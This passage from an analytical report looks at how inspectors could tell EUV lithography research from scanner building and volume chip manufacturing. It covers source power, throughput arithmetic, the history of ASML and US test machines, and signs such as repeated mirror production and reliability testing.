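Mistaking the power at the plasma for the power at the intermediate focus exaggerates what a site can do and leads to false alarms. An inspector can also underestimate a site if a secret program reports the power after several mirrors and the inspector reads it as the power at the plasma. Either way, the inspector can check a claim by asking for the laser power and the conversion efficiency. If the power claimed at the intermediate focus is more than about a quarter of their product, the figure is probably the power at the plasma or an error.

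By the same arithmetic, replacing Langdao's 1 kW laser with a 20 kW one would give 80 W at the intermediate focus and about 64 wafers an hour, if the conversion efficiency and collector stayed the same. In practice, the stronger laser would throw more tin at the collector, and the droplets would have to arrive at the right place and time under much rougher conditions. According to HK01, Langdao's separate high-power line has completed only a proof of principle. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) puts mass production three to five years away and names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Even so, an analyst would learn more from an order for a much larger drive laser than from another announcement about the 15 W prototype.

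### Brightness for inspection, power for production

A light source can emit as much as Langdao's 15 W without being meant for chip production. Photonics Media's *Related EUV Light Source* describes a mask-inspection product from Energetiq Technology that emits 20 W of EUV into a hemisphere. If a fifth of that light reached a scanner, the scanner would expose about 4 wafers an hour, more than with Langdao's source. A rule that treated 15 W at the plasma as a sign of chip production would therefore also flag the Energetiq product.

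Inspection tools need brightness more than total power because they look at a very small area. Multiplying the brightness $B$ by the area and the solid angle that an instrument can accept gives the power that the instrument can use:

$$P_{\text{usable}} = B \times (\text{area} \times \text{solid angle})$$

Engineers call the product in brackets the étendue. No arrangement of mirrors can fit the light from a large, dim plasma into an instrument with a small étendue. For Langdao's source, Tom's Hardware lists a brightness of 100 W per square millimeter per steradian and an étendue of 0.001 mm²·sr. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 W of usable light, which is plenty for a microscope, but a scanner would need almost 9 hours to expose each wafer with it.

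A scanner lights a strip 26 mm wide. If the strip is 1 mm high and the light fills a cone with a numerical aperture of 0.33, the scanner can accept an étendue of about 9 mm²·sr, which is 9,000 times the microscope's. Doubling the diameter of a plasma without changing its total power cuts its brightness to a quarter. This would remove most of the microscope's light but hardly any of the scanner's.

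Fomenkov explains that ASML uses a weak first laser pulse to spread each tin droplet until it fills the main beam. The laser can then heat a larger volume of tin, which raises the conversion efficiency to as much as 6%. Designers of inspection sources instead prefer a compact plasma. Langdao gives a plasma size of 60 microns, which fits inspection and small exposure tests, though the design could still change.

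Very weak sources can also be intense enough for experiments. IEEE Spectrum's *New EUV Source Can Aid Next-Gen Photolithography* describes a laser-driven gas source at imec, which the supplier's chief executive called "a measurement source, not a source for fab photolithography". Its beam is much too weak for making chips, but it can light an area about a micron across brightly enough to test resists. The Jena group reports 3 microwatts from a similar source, enough to deliver 30 mJ/cm² to one square micron in a tenth of a millisecond, but delivering the same dose to a whole wafer would take 95 days.

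EUVIC Optics, a company in Shenzhen, seems to be starting with inspection. In November 2026, *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* reported that the company had raised about $7 million, mostly from the Singaporean fund Vertex Ventures, to develop light sources that use lasers and tin droplets. According to TecnoAndroid's *EuvLight raccoglie 50 milioni di yuan per la luce EUV cinese*, the company's prototype fits on a table, and its founder offers it for finding defects in chips and developing resists.

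Those are ordinary research and factory uses. The design also differs from ASML's. According to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу*, EUVIC uses solid-state lasers instead of carbon dioxide lasers, a collector assembled from many small mirrors, and wider nozzles that should clog less often. A hydrogen flow and a film of carbon nanotubes protect the mirrors from tin. An analyst looking for copies of ASML's equipment might therefore miss some purchases, such as the lasers.

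Neither article gives the power of EUVIC's light source, so readers can't calculate from them how many wafers it could expose. The company's stated uses need little light. For example, exposing a square centimeter of resist to 30 mJ/cm² in one second takes 30 milliwatts at the resist. If EUVIC started to advertise tens of watts at the intermediate focus, inspection would no longer be a convincing explanation of what the source is for.

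The type of plasma doesn't show whether a source is intended for lithography either. *Characteristics of laser induced discharge tin plasma and its extreme ultraviolet radiation* discusses sources in which a laser triggers an electrical discharge through tin. The paper calls them promising for mask inspection because they are bright, simple and cheap. But Chinese teams are also pursuing this type of source for lithography, according to 陳 in the Taiwanese news article *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕*.

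### What ASML's machines do now

Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026), which draws on Reuters, gives 600 W and 220 wafers an hour for ASML's current machines. Shilov (2026), in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, puts their power at about 500 W. The difference matters little here because the wafers-per-hour figure comes from the manufacturer, not the formula.

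At 220 an hour, a wafer takes 16.4 seconds in total, less than the overhead alone in the 2016 calculation, so ASML has clearly made the rest of the machine faster as well. Its published speeds for the NXE:3400C at 20 and 30 mJ/cm² already imply an overhead of about 10 seconds. Putting a modern source into the formula therefore requires updating $t_0$ and $\eta$ too. For a weak source the overhead hardly matters, since cutting it from 17 to 10 seconds would change Langdao's output by less than 1%.

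In February 2026 ASML announced that its light source had reached 1,000 W in tests and that it expected about 330 wafers an hour by 2030. The source doubles the number of tin droplets to 100,000 a second and hits each one three times, twice to shape it and once to heat it. Michael Purvis, who leads the work on ASML's sources, told Reuters that the system can sustain this power under the conditions customers require. But an ASML spokesperson told Heise that the tests were a research milestone and not yet a commercial one.

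More light alone would not give 330 wafers an hour. The plan is to raise power by 67% and output by 50%. If only the power changed, reaching that output would require an overhead of less than 3 seconds per wafer, which is hard to believe for a machine that has to expose 96 fields. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* reports that the new system will also need projection optics that pass more light, faster wafer and mask stages, and new resists.

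A limit on chip output would have to allow for such improvements. Heise reports that customers might be able to fit the new modules into existing scanners, though ASML can't yet confirm this. If they can, a country could raise its exposure capacity by half without acquiring any new scanners, and inspectors who only counted scanners would miss the increase. They would also need to record each scanner's source power.

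### From exposures to finished wafers

A wafer goes through the scanner once for every layer that needs EUV light. Suppose an advanced chip needs 20 such layers, $L$, and the machine is available for a share $a$ of the month's 720 hours. The number of finished wafers a month is then

$$F = \frac{720\, a\, W}{L}$$

At 80% availability, each wafer exposed per hour becomes about 29 finished wafers a month. The table applies this rate to Langdao's source and to ASML's machines. The first two rows assume that Langdao's source is in a complete scanner like ASML's of 2016, though no one has reported that Langdao has such a scanner. The last column shows how many machines would be needed to finish 10,000 wafers a month, a modest output for a commercial factory.

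| Machine | Power at intermediate focus | Wafers exposed per hour | Finished wafers per month | Machines for 10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langdao's source, measured at the plasma | 3 W | 3.4 | 97 | 104 |
| Langdao's source, if the 15 W were at intermediate focus | 15 W | 16 | 450 | 22 |
| ASML's 2016 test | 125 W | 85 | 2,400 | 4.1 |
| ASML's current machines | 500–600 W | 220 | 6,300 | 1.6 |
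| ASML's plan for 2030 | 1,000 W | 330 | 9,500 | 1.1 |

An availability of 80% is a generous assumption for a prototype. In 2016, two of the five customer machines in Fomenkov's slides fell short of 80% even in their best four weeks. Langdao claims just over 100 hours of continuous operation for its source. In 100 hours, a scanner using that source would make about 340 exposures, enough to finish 17 wafers.

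Factories also fall short of the rated speed. In a manufacturing readiness test at one customer's site, ASML's machine averaged 800 wafers a day over two weeks, about half of what the formula gives for the 80 W sources customers were using at the time.

No company would build a commercial factory around 104 slow scanners. Each one would need its own optics, stages and cleanroom space, and the optics are no easier to make for a slow machine than for a fast one. The 200 W that IEEE Spectrum describes as necessary for chip fabrication is the level at which EUV made commercial sense. A state that couldn't buy chips might run a secret program at a cost per chip that would bankrupt a company.

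The output also looks less trivial when counted in chips rather than wafers. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large AI chips and half of them work. One scanner that finished 97 wafers a month would then produce about 2,900 working chips a month, or 35,000 a year, and ten such scanners would produce 350,000 a year. Whether this counts as a significant breach depends on how low the agreement sets its limit.

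A program short of EUV light could also print some fine layers with repeated DUV exposures and save its EUV scanner for the hardest ones. If only 5 layers needed EUV, the same 3 W would be enough to finish nearly 390 wafers a month.

Low source power is therefore weak evidence that a site is harmless if the site also has full-field optics and working stages. Without them, a source of a few watts is about what one would expect at an inspection company. An inspector who finds a slow but complete scanner should ask how many more the owner plans to build.

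### Accelerators that could feed several scanners

So far, each scanner has had its own source. An accelerator could supply many scanners at once, and it would not need tin, a powerful drive laser or a collector.

Ordinary synchrotrons are too weak for this because their electrons emit light independently, so the waves mostly fail to reinforce one another. If $N$ electrons travel in a bunch, the total power is

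$$P = P_1\left[N + N(N-1)F\right]$$

where $P_1$ is the power from one electron and $F$ runs from 0, when the electrons are spread out over many wavelengths, to 1, when they are all in step. In the first case the power grows with $N$, and in the second with $N^2$. Since a bunch may hold millions of electrons or more, even a small $F$ makes an enormous difference. For light of 13.5 nm, the bunches have to be only a few nanometers long.

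A group at Tsinghua University is developing steady-state microbunching, which is meant to keep tiny electron bunches circulating in a ring so that they radiate strongly on every turn. Zhang's *China plans to build a giant chip factory driven by particle accelerator* describes a planned ring 100 to 150 meters in circumference, with several lithography machines around it. The group was discussing a site in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. The light would also serve scientific research, so such a ring could be both a production site and a research facility.

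A free-electron laser reaches a similar result by sending a fast electron beam through a long row of magnets. The light that the electrons emit pushes them into tiny bunches, which makes them emit more strongly. The best-known project for chipmaking belongs to xLight, an American startup. In June 2026 the U.S. government signed a final award of $150 million to xLight for a prototype at the Albany NanoTech complex in New York, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*.

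xLight doesn't plan to build scanners. It wants to replace the plasma source in ASML's machines, and 陳 reports that its laser could in theory produce about 5 kW and feed up to 20 of them. Split evenly, and with no losses on the way, that is 250 W each. Twenty scanners like ASML's of 2016 would each expose about 120 wafers an hour at that power, and together they would finish some 70,000 wafers a month. This assumes that xLight can reach 5 kW at 13.5 nm. The company is also aiming at wavelengths between 2 and 7 nm, for which today's scanner mirrors would not work.

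None of this is close to production. 陳 lists remaining problems, including shielding against radiation, supplying megawatts of electricity, and connecting the laser to a scanner that ASML designed around its own source. xLight hopes to have a prototype ready for a production environment by 2028. ASML has worked with xLight on technical demonstrations, but Shilov reports that ASML is staying with plasma sources and its goal of 1,000 W.

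An installation like this would be hard for an analyst to identify because it would look like a physics laboratory. Jacobs, in *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger is back in chipmaking with an xLight deal*, writes that a planned xLight installation would measure about 100 by 50 meters and stand outside the chip factory. A satellite picture would show a long, heavily shielded building with a large power supply, and many accelerators unrelated to chips also fit that description.

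Some accelerator research is intended for the chip industry but not for printing chips. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Take a Major Step Toward Smaller, Cheaper Free-Electron Lasers* reports that physicists in Dresden and near Paris have stabilized a compact laser that accelerates electrons over a few millimeters of plasma. It now emits at 272 nm, and the group's next goal is EUV light for inspecting chips. An intelligence report that mentioned only "a free-electron laser for EUV and semiconductors" would fit this project and xLight's equally well.

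The power at the end of each beamline would help to tell research from production. XIL-II receives 11 milliwatts, while a scanner under xLight's plan would receive 250 W, about 23,000 times as much. But a facility could run one strong beamline among a dozen weak ones, or turn the power down during an inspection. So an inspector would also have to follow every beamline, including any that lead into the building next door, and see whether it ends at a sample chamber or at a scanner with wafers going in and out.

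## Whether a site is building a scanner

The analyst has to find out what a site's light source is used for, because a physics laboratory can have a strong source and a scanner can have a weak one. The analyst can check for projection optics that cover a full field, stages that move mask and wafer in step, sensors that measure overlay, equipment that handles 300 mm wafers in vacuum, and a single machine that combines them all. Some laboratories with no interest in scanners pass some of these checks, and at least one real scanner project would have failed some.

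### Optics that cover a full field

A scanner's optics image only a thin strip of the field at a time. Three US national laboratories built an experimental machine, the Engineering Test Stand, around 2000. Lee, Tichenor and colleagues report in *Lithographic Evaluation of the EUV Engineering Test Stand* that its four mirrors lit and imaged an arc 24 mm long and 1.5 mm wide. Moving the mask and wafer through this arc extended the printed field to 24 by 32.5 mm. Inspectors should therefore ask how long a strip the optics can keep sharp, since 24 to 26 mm is enough to print a large chip.

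Resist and mask researchers work on small areas, so they have little use for optics that are sharp only in a thin arc. Such optics also can't print much without moving stages, which suggests that their owner plans to build a scanner.

A metrology beamline might have such mirrors in its chamber only because they are a customer's samples. An inspector can also make the opposite mistake and overlook mirrors meant for a scanner. The laboratories made a second, better set of mirrors for the test stand and first tried it at Berkeley's synchrotron. Tichenor, Replogle and colleagues explain in *Performance upgrades in the EUV Engineering Test Stand* that the station there exposed one spot at a time, only 100 microns across. Anyone who judged the station by its printed wafers would have taken it for a micro-exposure tool. An inspector needs to see the optical design and should ask where the mirrors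 are going next.

### Stages that move in step

Each point on the wafer receives light for as long as it takes to cross the bright strip. If the wafer moves slightly too fast or too slowly for the image during that time, the image slides over the resist and blurs. For a relative speed error $\varepsilon$ and a strip of width $w$, the blur is

$$b = \varepsilon w$$

Lee and colleagues say the error in the ratio of the stage speeds must not exceed one part in 100,000. With a strip 1.5 mm wide, that causes 15 nm of blur, which is tolerable for lines 100 nm wide. The test stand's optics magnified slightly more than designed, so the team had to change the speed ratio by 90 parts per million. Without this correction, the blur would have been 135 nm, wider than the lines. The two stages also moved in directions that differed by 210 microradians, enough to smear the image sideways by another 315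 nm.

The team found both corrections by printing test patterns at different settings. Such records would be strong evidence of a scanner, since a tool that exposes one stationary spot at a time doesn't need them. The stages must also move with little vibration. Tichenor and colleagues specified less than 7 nm and measured 2 to 4 nm over most of the wafer stage's range, with the wafer moving at 10 mm a second and the mask at 40.

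Chip factories and makers of older lithography machines also have stages as good as those in an EUV scanner. The Japanese manufacturer Nikon, for example, sells a DUV scanner with a field of 26 by 33 mm. DUV light travels through air, so stages built for a vacuum are stronger evidence of EUV work, but not proof. Nikon once built a research tool that projected a mask pattern with electrons, which also need a vacuum. *Full-field exposure performance of electron projection lithography tool* gives its field as 20 by 25 mm. An inspector who finds scanning stages therefore has to find out which optics they are for.

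### Sensors for overlay

In an article by Raaijmakers, ASML's Bart Paarhuis explains that an overlay error raises the electrical resistance between layers, so the chip runs slower and uses more energy. In one of ASML's tests, the scanner prints 49 marks in a field and later finds them with its own alignment sensor.

Single-layer resist tests and mask microscopes don't need alignment sensors. But researchers who make test transistors have to align several layers, and any DUV scanner can do this to within a few nanometers. Nikon's electron tool aligned layers to within about 30 nm. Alignment sensors are therefore most informative when they are inside an EUV machine and cover whole fields on whole wafers.

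The absence of overlay results is weaker evidence than their presence, because a team still trying to print one good layer can postpone the second. Tichenor and colleagues, for example, describe sensors that measured the test stand's dose and image sharpness, but they report no overlay result.

### Large wafers in a vacuum

Moving a 300 mm wafer into a vacuum chamber takes an airlock, a robot, and a device that turns the wafer to the right angle. *EUVL into production* (Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner, 2009) lists all three among the parts ASML developed for the NXE:3100, its first pre-production EUV scanner. Ordinary scanners hold the wafer flat by suction, which doesn't work in a vacuum, so EUV scanners use electrostatic clamps for the wafer and the mask. *Progress in EUV lithography towards manufacturing from an exposure tool perspective* (Hermans, Laidler and colleagues, 2012) notes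 that these clamps can disturb overlay and that, because the mask is a mirror, any unevenness in it distorts the printed pattern.

Looking for equipment that handles 300 mm wafers in a vacuum is probably the weakest of the five checks for whether a site is building a scanner. A resist chemist can work with small pieces of silicon, but imec's interference beamline takes 300 mm wafers, and so do the etching machines and electron microscopes in any modern chip factory, which also work in a vacuum. The check could also miss a real scanner, since the Engineering Test Stand used eight-inch (about 200 mm) wafers.

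Automatic mask handling may be a better sign. The NXE:3100 had a robot inside the vacuum and an internal store for six masks. A factory needs to switch masks quickly between layers and products, whereas a laboratory that prints test patterns can usually change them by hand.

### Parts that belong to one machine

Even companies that build scanners work on the parts separately at first. Stoeldraijer and colleagues show that ASML divided the NXE:3100 into sections, so one team could check the light while others tested how wafers and masks moved. ASML joined the sections and measured imaging, overlay and throughput only after these tests. SemiWiki, a semiconductor news site, reports that ASML split its later high-NA machine, which has a larger numerical aperture, into four subsystems that it could test separately. A secret program could keep such subsystems in different cities until late in the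 project.

The connections between the parts may reveal a scanner earlier. In 2009, ASML planned to control the dose from its prototype light source using the scanner's own sensors. A source for resist tests also needs dose control, but it doesn't need to exchange signals with a moving mask stage. An inspector could ask for wiring diagrams, control software and drawings of the frame that will hold the parts.

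A site with a complete EUV scanner may have bought it for legitimate research. In a verification regime, ASML's delivery records should quickly confirm the purchase. If a full-field scanner appears in no one's records, someone other than ASML built it.

### The Engineering Test Stand

The test stand shows what a real project looks like at an early stage. According to *EUV Engineering Test Stand*, it was meant to demonstrate full-field EUV imaging and supply data for developing production tools. *System integration and performance of the EUV engineering test stand* (2001) describes its first images, which the team printed with the stages stationary. Scanned images followed the same year.

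By 2002 the machine could print 100 nm features as well in motion as at rest. It could print lines as narrow as 90 nm, but the target was 70 nm. Its first mirrors scattered so much light that a dark line two microns wide received about 40% as much light as its bright surroundings. A commercial machine would need to keep that figure below 10%.

It was also slow. A full field took about 4 minutes, so the 96 fields of a 300 mm wafer would have taken more than six hours. The stages could have moved the wafer some 70 times faster, but there wasn't enough light. *LPP Source Development and Operation in the Engineering Test Stand* (Goldsmith, Kubiak and Ballard, 2010) gives the goal as the equivalent of ten 300 mm wafers an hour. That required 15 W of EUV at the plasma, of which the first mirrors had to collect 4.4 W. Lee and colleagues were using a 500 W laser and had demonstrated a conversion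 efficiency of 0.5%, which makes 2.5 W. At that efficiency, even the planned 1,500 W laser would have produced only half the light needed.

An inspector in 2002 would have found full-field optics and synchronized stages together in the test stand, but no published overlay data and no 300 mm wafers. The inspector should have concluded that this was a tool-building program. The laboratories planned to open the test stand to outside users, and nothing suggests that they meant to build a series of such machines.

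### The Alpha Demo Tools

In August 2006, ASML announced that it had shipped two "alpha demo tools", one to imec in Belgium and one to a university research center in Albany, New York, only after the machines had met its targets for full-field scanning and overlay (ASML, 2006). *Performance of the full field EUV systems* (Meiling, Boon and colleagues, 2008) gives the field as 26 by 33 mm and the numerical aperture as 0.25. The light came from an electrical discharge in tin. The paper also reports the first working full-field chip with a layer printed by EUV. By September 2008, the machines had an overlay of 5 nm and had printed lines at a half-pitch of 28 nm, according to ASML (2008).

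Their speed is harder to establish. Stoeldraijer and colleagues give 5 wafers an hour, but *EUV lithography: on the brink of volume production* (Optics.org, 2018) quotes an ASML manager who put the first prototype equipment at imec at 0.05, or one wafer every 20 hours. In 2008, ASML reported a tenfold increase since installation. imec (2011) then said the NXE:3100 was 20 times as fast as its alpha tool under comparable conditions. If the newer machine was exposing at most 60 wafers an hour, the alpha tool exposed at most 3. The figure of 5 was probably a rating that the machine at imec rarely or never reached.

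The alpha tools needed little light. For 5 wafers an hour at 10 mJ/cm², the throughput formula gives about 2 W at the intermediate focus with the optics of ASML's 2016 scanner. Optics of the alpha tools' period wasted more light, and ASML's figures for the NXE:3100 suggest that about 11 W is more realistic. If Langdao's prototype source delivers the estimated 3 W, it could run a similar machine at one or two wafers an hour.

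Nikon reached a similar stage with EUV1, a full-field scanner it set up at Selete, a Japanese research consortium. *Recent progress in developing an extreme ultraviolet full-field exposure tool at Selete* (2009) reports 25 nm lines with the stages at rest but only 45 nm lines with the stages moving, which shows how much harder scanning is. Miura gives the scanner's overlay as 10 nm.

### From the NXE:3100 to volume use

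ASML planned the NXE:3100 for 60 wafers an hour at 10 mJ/cm². In 2009 its light source reached 70 W, but only in bursts of 0.4 seconds, about long enough to expose one field, and Stoeldraijer and colleagues estimated that the scanner would need twice that power. *EUV lithography at chipmakers has started* (Wagner, Bacelar and colleagues, 2011) reports that one machine was working at a chipmaker by April 2011 and another was on its way.

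Banine (2013), in *EUV lithography: status, future requirements and challenges*, gives a range of 6 to 60 wafers an hour and says that machines of this model had exposed more than 46,000 wafers in about three years. Together they averaged roughly 42 wafers a day, which a single machine at its target speed would expose in less than an hour.

The table compares the three stages. The test stand's power is a calculated figure for the plasma, while the other two rows show power at the intermediate focus. The last column shows the number of years until 2019, when chipmakers began to use EUV in volume.

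| Machine | First images or delivery | Resolution | Overlay | EUV power | Wafers per hour | Years to volume use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering Test Stand | 2001 | 90–100 nm (target 70) | None reported | 2.5 W (target 15 W) | About 0.16 (target 10) | 18 |
| Alpha Demo Tools | 2006 | 28 nm by 2008 | 5 nm by 2008 | 2–11 W (estimate) | 0.05 at first (rated 5) | 13 |
| NXE:3100 | 2010–2011 | 27 nm | 4 nm | 70 W in bursts (target about 140 W) | 6–60 (target 60) | 8–9 |

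The people closest to the work expected much faster progress. In 2006 ASML thought it could ship pre-production machines as early as 2009, and in 2011 Wagner and colleagues expected volume manufacturing in 2013. The light source was a large part of the delay. In late 2013 it could repeatedly deliver 50 W, and ASML didn't have a 250 W source ready for its commercial machines until around the end of 2017. In February 2018 Optics.org reported a record of 140 wafers an hour. ASML shipped 26 EUV machines in 2019 (ASML, 2023).

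A newcomer might not need 18 years, because it would know that the method works and roughly how. ASML's next generation of scanners is moving much faster. *High-NA EUV tool in Veldhoven will start churning out wafers 24/7* (van Gerven, 2024) describes the opening in June 2024 of a laboratory where chipmakers can try out a high-NA scanner. *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that a later model passed Intel's tests, which required 175 wafers an hour and an overlay of 0.7 nm. Intel plans to start early production with it in 2027, three years after the laboratory opened. ASML already had suppliers, working light sources and experienced customers, so a newcomer would need more than three years, but probably fewer than 18.

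### Why the owner doesn't settle it

National laboratories built the first integrated full-field EUV machine, and ASML shipped its first such machines to research institutes. This early history contradicts the reasonable assumption that companies build scanners and public institutes do research.

The test stand's ownership was confusing enough that a foreign analyst could have called it a weapons project, an industrial project or open science, and found documents to support each view. One of the laboratories that built it, Lawrence Livermore, also designs nuclear weapons, and the catalog entry for *EUV Engineering Test Stand* lists the Energy Department's Office of Defense Programs as sponsor. Tichenor and colleagues acknowledge funding from a consortium of six chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and AMD.

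Judged by its topics, imec's research program would have looked harmless. *IMEC installing world's first 'extreme' UV process tool* (2006) lists resists, mask defects and mask cleaning among them, all of which other laboratories study without a scanner. More than 30 partners took part in imec's lithography program, including nine of the world's leading chipmakers. When imec started installing its NXE:3100 in 2011, it said its work would now include a "manufacturability study". It also runs the high-NA laboratory jointly with ASML.

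imec was not building scanners in any of these cases, so a finding that it ran a secret production program would have been a false alarm. But an analyst who dismissed the site because a research institute owned it would have overlooked one of the two most advanced EUV scanners in the world. The program that mattered was at the manufacturer, and the machine at imec would have led the analyst there.

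### How much warning each check would have given

The next table applies the checks to this history. We assume the analyst had access to the machine or its builders' papers. The first date comes from a test of the stand's original mirrors, published in November 2000 and cited by Lee and colleagues.

| Check | First machine to pass | Year | Warning before 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-field EUV optics | Engineering Test Stand | 2000 | 19 years |
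| Mask and wafer stages scanning in step | Engineering Test Stand | 2001 | 18 years |
| Overlay between layers | Alpha Demo Tools | 2006 | 13 years |
| 300 mm wafers in vacuum | Alpha Demo Tools | 2006 | 13 years |
| All of these in one machine | Alpha Demo Tools | 2006 | 13 years |

Requiring all five would have delayed the warning by about five years compared with requiring only the optics and the stages. Those two together are a good threshold for treating a site as a scanner project, if they are for the same machine. The electron tool and the DUV scanner would not have met it, and neither would any of the interference beamlines, mask microscopes or micro-exposure tools. Overlay and wafer handling then help show how far the project has come.

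A secret program would give less warning because its builders wouldn't publish. The American laboratories described their stages, mirrors and failures in conference papers, so a foreign analyst could have made most of the checks by reading them. At a closed site, the analyst could get the same evidence only from an inspection, a defector or a careless supplier. The secret prototype in Shenzhen was reportedly generating EUV light by the time outsiders heard of it, though it had yet to produce working chips. ASML's alpha tools had made working chips by early 2008, 11 years before volume use.

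Passing every check also does not mean that volume production will follow. Nikon had a full-field scanner with working overlay by about 2010 and was already studying a machine for volume manufacturing, yet ASML is still the only company that sells EUV scanners.

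## Whether a scanner program is headed for volume manufacturing

The best evidence that a program is heading for volume production is usually outside the scanner, in the workshops that supply its parts and the factory meant to use it. A team with one working scanner, as Nikon had, may want to build ten more or only to learn from it, and the machine looks the same in both cases.

### More than one machine

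Building several identical machines, or several identical sets of parts, is the clearest sign that a program is headed for volume manufacturing. Two may not be enough. The laboratories behind the Engineering Test Stand made a second set of mirrors because the first scattered too much light, and a research team might want a second machine to run while it takes the first apart. Identical light sources alone are weak evidence, since a company can sell them for other uses. EUVIC Optics, for example, offers its source for inspection and resist development and, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу*, plans to spend part of its new funding on expanding its market presence.

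A scanner program is unlikely to be for research if its sets of hardware include full-field optics and scanning stages, and the team builds the third set from the same drawings as the second. Researchers usually change something from one set to the next.

Mirrors could give the earliest warning because each takes months to make, as Reuters notes from the website of Zeiss, ASML's supplier. If a workshop has to finish $R$ items a year and each occupies a workstation for $T$ years, it needs

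$$N = RT$$

workstations. Suppose a scanner has ten mirrors and each takes six months. One scanner a year would then keep five workstations busy, which a maker of telescope mirrors might also have. Ten scanners a year would need fifty, and an inspector could ask who was going to buy all those mirrors.

### Running for weeks without a failure

A factory needs scanners that keep running, so a production program has to find out how often its machine breaks down. If failures happen at random, on average once every $m$ hours, the chance of running for $t$ hours without one is

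$$P = e^{-t/m}$$

This falls to 5% when $t$ is three times $m$. A run of 100 hours without a failure, about what Langdao Silex claims for its light source, therefore shows with 95% confidence only that $m$ is at least 33 hours. If each repair took a day, a machine that failed every 33 hours would be available 58% of the time. To show that $m$ is at least 500 hours, which would make the machine available 95% of the time, the team would have to run it for about nine weeks without a failure.

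A long test or a manufacturability study doesn't by itself show that a site is developing a scanner for volume manufacturing. Printing a test pattern doesn't take nine weeks, but companies that sell inspection sources to factories also run long tests, and imec has studied manufacturability on a scanner it didn't build. Research alone doesn't explain a program in which the site's own scanner, not just its light source, prints the same pattern on thousands of wafers while staff log every stoppage.

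Machines in series production eventually process far more wafers than pre-production machines. ASML's pre-production NXE:3100s had processed 46,000. *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026) reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which makes older DUV scanners, claims its machines have processed more than 10 million.

Spare parts are harder to interpret. Any laboratory that runs a tin plasma will wear out collectors, and a team that can't legally reorder a part has good reason to stockpile it. Spare wafer clamps and stage motors for several machines, stored at a chip plant, would be much harder to explain as research supplies.

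### Places to build them and people to repair them

The formula for mirror workstations also works for assembly bays. If a machine takes six months to assemble, a builder needs two or three bays to make five machines a year and ten bays to make twenty. ASML is trying to raise output in both ways the formula allows. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that it was making better use of its manufacturing space and building each machine faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*.

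A large clean hall with a crane is weak evidence of volume manufacturing because a single experiment can fill it. Several equal bays holding scanners at different stages of completion would be an assembly line, whatever the facility is called.

Service crews may be easier to find than bays. In a laboratory, the people who designed a machine usually repair it. A manufacturer has to train technicians who had no part in the design, write manuals for them and send them to customers. Permanent crews at a chip plant, on call day and night for a scanner of the same design as others elsewhere, would rule out a research instrument. A few visiting technicians would not, because they could be installing one.

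### Masks for real products and a plant to use them

A chip with 20 EUV layers needs 20 EUV masks, plus others for the layers that DUV machines print. Researchers generally need only a few masks with test patterns. They sometimes print part of a real chip, as they had done for a single layer with ASML's alpha tools by 2008, so one product mask is compatible with research, but a complete set for a commercial design, with duplicates and protective pellicles, is not. An inspector could count the masks and check which layers they cover without studying the circuits, which the chip's designer would want to keep secret.

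Chipmakers also prepare for scanners well before the machines arrive. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* (April 2026) reports that Samsung ordered about 20 EUV machines for one plant, part of a purchase of 70 lithography machines. SK hynix committed 11.9 trillion won to EUV machines for several plants, with deliveries running to the end of 2026. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) describes customers already eager to secure orders for 2030.

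In most countries, an analyst who found a plant with strengthened floors and hydrogen lines would first ask whether it was built for ASML's EUV machines. That is less likely in China, because ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer there. A Chinese chipmaker might still leave room for ASML's machines, hoping that governments will lift the export controls. The size of the spaces could help show which machines they are for. Reuters reports that the Shenzhen prototype is many times larger than ASML's machines, so a plant with several spaces of that size would not be meant for ASML equipment. But a production version of the prototype might be smaller.

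### Delivery targets

A target for how many machines will be built is more informative than a target for working chips. "Working chips by 2028" could mean one wafer of test chips from one machine, while "20 machines in 2027" can only mean series production. Either target may be too optimistic, because state-backed research projects are under pressure to show results, as the materials scientist Kim Hyung-joon told The Korea Herald, according to The Tribune. ASML's own early targets slipped by years.

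Contracts are better evidence than announcements. If a chipmaker has paid a deposit and agreed on the tests each machine must pass, and the builder has ordered parts on a matching schedule, both companies expect the machines to make chips. A research institute might sign a similar contract for one machine, so the number ordered also matters.

### Secrecy, recruitment and silence

A hidden production program would presumably keep quiet and hire experienced people, but so would an ordinary company with a valuable technology. ASML told Reuters that only selected employees have access to its EUV knowledge. Export controls give Chinese buyers another reason for secrecy. Reuters' sources say that networks of intermediaries sometimes hide the final buyer of lithography parts, but a research institute under sanctions might also want to hide its purchases.

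Recruitment is often open. In March 2025, the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, a state institute, advertised "uncapped" salaries on its website for lithography researchers with doctorates. Reuters found policy documents describing a national drive, begun in 2019, that offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) to semiconductor experts working abroad. Such offers are weak evidence of secret production because they are common across much of China's chip industry.

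A researcher's career can easily mislead readers about which program he works on. Asia Times found no public sign that the physicist Lin Nan had moved to Shenzhen or had any formal link to Huawei's reported program, although his background could suggest that he works on the Shenzhen machine. Reuters calls him ASML's former head of light source technology and lists him among the recruits, and his team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. The team also continued to publish, reporting in March 2025 that it had converted 3.42% of a solid-state laser's energy into EUV light and expected to reach 6% eventually.

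When a group stops publishing, chance may be enough to explain it. If a group publishes two relevant papers a year on average, at random times, the probability that it publishes none in a given year is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. Among the 32 research sites estimated earlier, four or five would publish nothing each year by chance. If several groups with different specialties, such as optics, stages and plasma physics, stopped within a few months of one another, that would suggest a joint scanner project, especially if their members then appeared at the same address. It still wouldn't show how many scanners the project was meant to produce.

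### The Shenzhen prototype

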